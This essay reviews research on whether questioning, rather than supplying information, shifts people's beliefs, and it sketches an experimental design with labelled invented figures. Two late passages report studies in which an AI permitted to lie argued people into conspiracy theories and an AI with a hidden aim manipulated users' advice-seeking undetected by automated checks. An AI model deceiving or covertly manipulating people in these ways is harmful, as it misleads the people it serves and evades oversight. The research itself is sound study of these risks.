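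The next experiment compared two kinds of follow-up question. Of 112 people, 47 explained how policies worked and 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Opinions became more moderate among those who explained and didn't change among those who gave reasons, though the difference between the groups was only borderline significant. In a third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest opinions, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can find reasons in their values or in hearsay, whereas explaining a mechanism forces them to confront what they don't know.

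These results would have been excellent evidence for the last step of the inference, that deliberation changes what people believe, but they did not hold up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three failed replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again felt they understood less after explaining, but their opinions were as extreme as before. Those who justified their opinions came to hold them more strongly. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that opinions were more extreme when people had set out their understanding of a policy.

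Asking people how a policy works seems to make them notice gaps in their knowledge, which is some evidence that they have thought about the policy. But it doesn't reliably change their opinions. A woman may admit that she can't explain how cameras reduce burglary and still want them, perhaps because her support never depended on knowing this.

### Explaining an inconsistency

An interviewer can also point out that two things a person believes don't fit together. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, gave 62 people problems of this sort. In one, worried people find it difficult to concentrate and a particular person is worried, but this person turns out to have no difficulty concentrating. Logically, people can give up either the general rule or the belief that the person is worried.

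When participants explained the conflict, 83 per cent of their classifiable explanations changed the rule, for instance by making an exception for people with good ways of coping. Another 60 people received explanations like these, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said how they would revise their beliefs. They changed the rule, or more than two of their beliefs, 86 per cent of the time. In a third experiment, which replaced the general rules with specific cases, people changed more beliefs than necessary in 67 per cent of their answers. On the simplest problems they changed 2.14 beliefs on average, when one would have been enough.

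A question about one inconsistency may therefore affect beliefs that the interviewer never mentioned. If a man who believes that cameras deter burglars hears that burglary rose in one town after it installed cameras, he might decide that cameras work only in town centres, which would change his view of many other towns.

The experiments don't show how much of this comes from explaining, because they had no group that revised its beliefs without an explanation. All the participants also learned a new fact that contradicted what they had been asked to believe. In the first experiment, the researchers inferred the revisions from participants' explanations instead of asking them what they now believed.

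### Conversations that supply something new

In deep canvassing, campaigners visit voters at home, ask about their experiences without judging the answers, and tell stories in return. In 2020 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported that doorstep arguments alone didn't change attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants, while otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories improved them for at least four months.

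That exchange involved both questions and new content. A voter may have changed his mind because he remembered a time when someone helped him, or because the canvasser told him about an immigrant's life. In later experiments, Kalla and Broockman found support for the second explanation, that hearing about another person's experiences changes minds. If so, deep canvassing is weak evidence that questions alone can do it.

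AI chatbots make it easier to vary one part of a conversation at a time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model summarised the theory in a sentence, and people rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss either the theory or an unrelated subject with the model. For discussions of the theory, they told the model to talk people out of it by responding to their particular evidence. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

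In the figures originally published, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Belief had not detectably rebounded after ten days or two months.

The journal *Science* later issued a warning about the paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset of September 2026, which has 748 people from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second, the reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan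 Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding itself therefore looks sound.

Members of the control group also described their theory, listed their evidence and rated their belief twice, but their belief fell by only 1 to 3 per cent. Rating a belief again after an unrelated chat therefore has little effect. But the people who discussed their theory both spent longer thinking about it and heard arguments against it, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the extra thinking from that of the arguments.

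### Taking out the facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out which part of the conversation was responsible by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people in total.

| What the researchers changed | What this tested | Did belief still fall as much? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tried to persuade without facts or arguments | Whether people need evidence | No, much less |
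| The AI gave information without trying to persuade | Whether it has to aim at persuasion | Yes |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | Whether length matters | Yes |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | Whether it has to seem neutral | Yes |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | Whether it has to seem friendly | Yes |
| People read one tailored message and had no conversation | Whether the back-and-forth matters | Yes |
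| People rated their belief before listing their evidence | Whether listing evidence distorts the first rating | Yes |

The version without facts comes closest to testing the effect of conversation alone. People still discussed their theory over several exchanges with an AI that told them it was false. If attention to the subject, or a wish to agree with the AI, had caused most of the original effect, this version should have worked nearly as well, but it did not. People also changed their minds after a single message with no follow-up questions, which also suggests that conversation was not the main cause.

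In the usual procedure, people list their evidence before they first rate their belief, so the measured change leaves out any effect of listing it. When the researchers moved the first rating earlier to include that effect (last row of the table), belief didn't fall noticeably further, so listing the evidence probably did little by itself. With 137 people in that group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

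None of these changes directly tested neutral follow-up questions. The AI without facts was still trying to persuade people, which may have annoyed some who would have reconsidered if asked politely. The results also don't imply that deliberation was unimportant, because the experiments varied what people heard, not how much they could think about it. Costello and colleagues suggest that good counterevidence makes people deliberate and then revise their beliefs.

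Other studies have varied whether people think they are talking to a human and how the AI argues. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also reduce belief when people think the AI is a human. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. An AI checked their claims and tailored its arguments either to their information or to their values. Both styles reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and the two styles did not differ significantly in their effect. The advantage over the simple statement makes it less likely that people were only giving way to a correction, because that statement was a correction too.

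People who change their minds in these conversations haven't necessarily reasoned well. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI, which was allowed to lie, argued against the theory with some people and for it with others. It substantially changed average belief in both directions, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the theory. It was much less able to promote conspiracies when told to use only accurate information. An interviewer therefore can't tell from belief ratings before and after a conversation whether someone was corrected or deceived.

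### How large the effect of persuasion can be

An argument can change opinions far more than most prompts to deliberate do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinions about a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) by 0.36 standard deviations. They also cite an average of 0.45 across nine trials of conversations about conspiracy theories. By comparison, time to think improved people's judgements of unfamiliar conspiracy theories by only 0.16 standard deviations.

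Velez and colleagues also had a chatbot slip arguments about basic income into ordinary conversations for eight weeks. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, partly because 40 per cent of those assigned to this chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. An interviewer who occasionally mentions a fact may therefore have little effect on opinions, but one who argues throughout could easily have a much larger effect than the questions do, if they have any.

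A chatbot's persuasiveness seems to depend a good deal on how much information it gives. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but that coached experts could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that adds a paragraph of background to each follow-up question is therefore poorly suited to measuring the effect of the questions themselves.

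Reading the transcript for signs of manipulation may not help either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice, and in some cases the AI had a hidden aim. They then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the results were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved.

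### A design that would separate the causes

To measure the effect of questions, researchers need to vary questions and information separately. Suppose they randomly assign 2,000 people to five equal groups. Everyone rates their support for street cameras from 0 to 100 before the experiment, straight after it and a month later. One group only gives these ratings. The other four also read a two-minute message and then answer follow-up questions for eight minutes. The message and the questions can each be about cameras or pets, and each of the four groups gets a different combination.

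The group that reads and talks only about pets shows whether and how much opinions about cameras change after an equally long interview on another subject. Velez and colleagues similarly had their comparison groups chat about autumn. The group that only repeats the rating shows whether the interview itself affects opinions, for instance by tiring people.

Keeping information out of the questions is hard, because even a hypothetical question can introduce a new idea. Researchers could restrict the questions to things the person has already mentioned, or have another group read the same questions without answering them. If reading the questions changes opinions as much as answering them, the effect probably comes from what the questions suggest.

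People also need to receive the same facts whether or not they are asked questions. A chatbot normally chooses its facts in response to what people say, so people who answer more questions may receive facts that are more relevant to them. *Just the Facts* avoided part of this problem by collecting everyone's reasons first, which allowed the AI to tailor even a single message. But this meant that even the control group had answered a "why?" question, so the experiment could measure only the effect of further questions. Giving everyone the same fixed message is less persuasive but makes it easier to isolate the effect of the questions.

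To check for demand effects, the researchers could tell a random half of each group that they expect support for cameras to rise, and the other half that they expect it to fall. If these explicit hints barely affect the ratings, the vaguer impressions people get from ordinary questions are unlikely to explain much. Costello and colleagues ran a weaker check of this kind when they told people that the AI wanted to change their minds. It was weaker because the warning might have made some people more compliant and others more resistant.

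The delayed rating should come in a separate survey that also covers other subjects, so that people don't answer right after being questioned about cameras. In the original conspiracy experiments, the effect was still present after two months. Fernbach and colleagues measured opinions only on the day of the experiment, so even if the moderation had replicated, nobody would know whether it lasted.

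### A worked example with invented figures

All the ratings in this table are invented.

| Group | Message about | Questions about | Before | Straight after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | – | – | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| Other topic | Pets | Pets | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Questions alone | Pets | Cameras | 60 | 55 | 58 |
| Facts alone | Cameras | Pets | 60 | 52 | 54 |
| Questions and facts | Cameras | Cameras | 60 | 45 | 50 |

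Support fell by 5 points among people who answered questions about cameras without receiving facts about them. A researcher with only this group might attribute the whole fall to questioning. But support also fell by 2 points among people who talked only about pets, so the effect of questioning alone is

(55 − 60) − (58 − 60) = −5 − (−2) = −3 points

The same calculation gives an effect of −8 − (−2) = −6 points for the facts alone and −15 − (−2) = −13 points for both together. If questions and facts worked independently, the combined effect would be −3 + (−6) = −9 points. The extra 4-point drop occurs only when people get both, perhaps because the questions made them think about the facts.

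In that case, no single share of the 13 points can be attributed to questioning, because its effect depends on whether people have facts about cameras. Adding questions lowers support by 3 points if they don't have those facts and by 7 points if they do. The 3-point figure is the relevant one for an interviewer who supplies no information.

Chance could still explain some of these differences. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 400 people, the margin of error for the effect of questioning alone is

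1.96 × 20 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 2.8 points

The true effect could therefore be anywhere from about −0.2 to −5.8 points. The estimate for the extra effect of combining questions and facts is even less certain, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. After a month, the effect of questioning alone is −1 point (−2 − (−1)), which is well within the margin of error. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

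Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. If questioning makes supporters 10 points more favourable and an equal number of opponents 10 points less favourable, the average doesn't change. The researchers should therefore also analyse supporters and opponents separately. They should compare each with people in the pets group who started with similar ratings, because extreme ratings tend to become more moderate anyway.

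Even a clear effect of questioning doesn't necessarily come from deliberation. To see whether the effect shrinks when people have less capacity to deliberate, the researchers could add a group that answers the same questions about cameras during a memory task. They would also have to check that this group understood the questions, because the memory task can make questions harder to understand as well as harder to think about.
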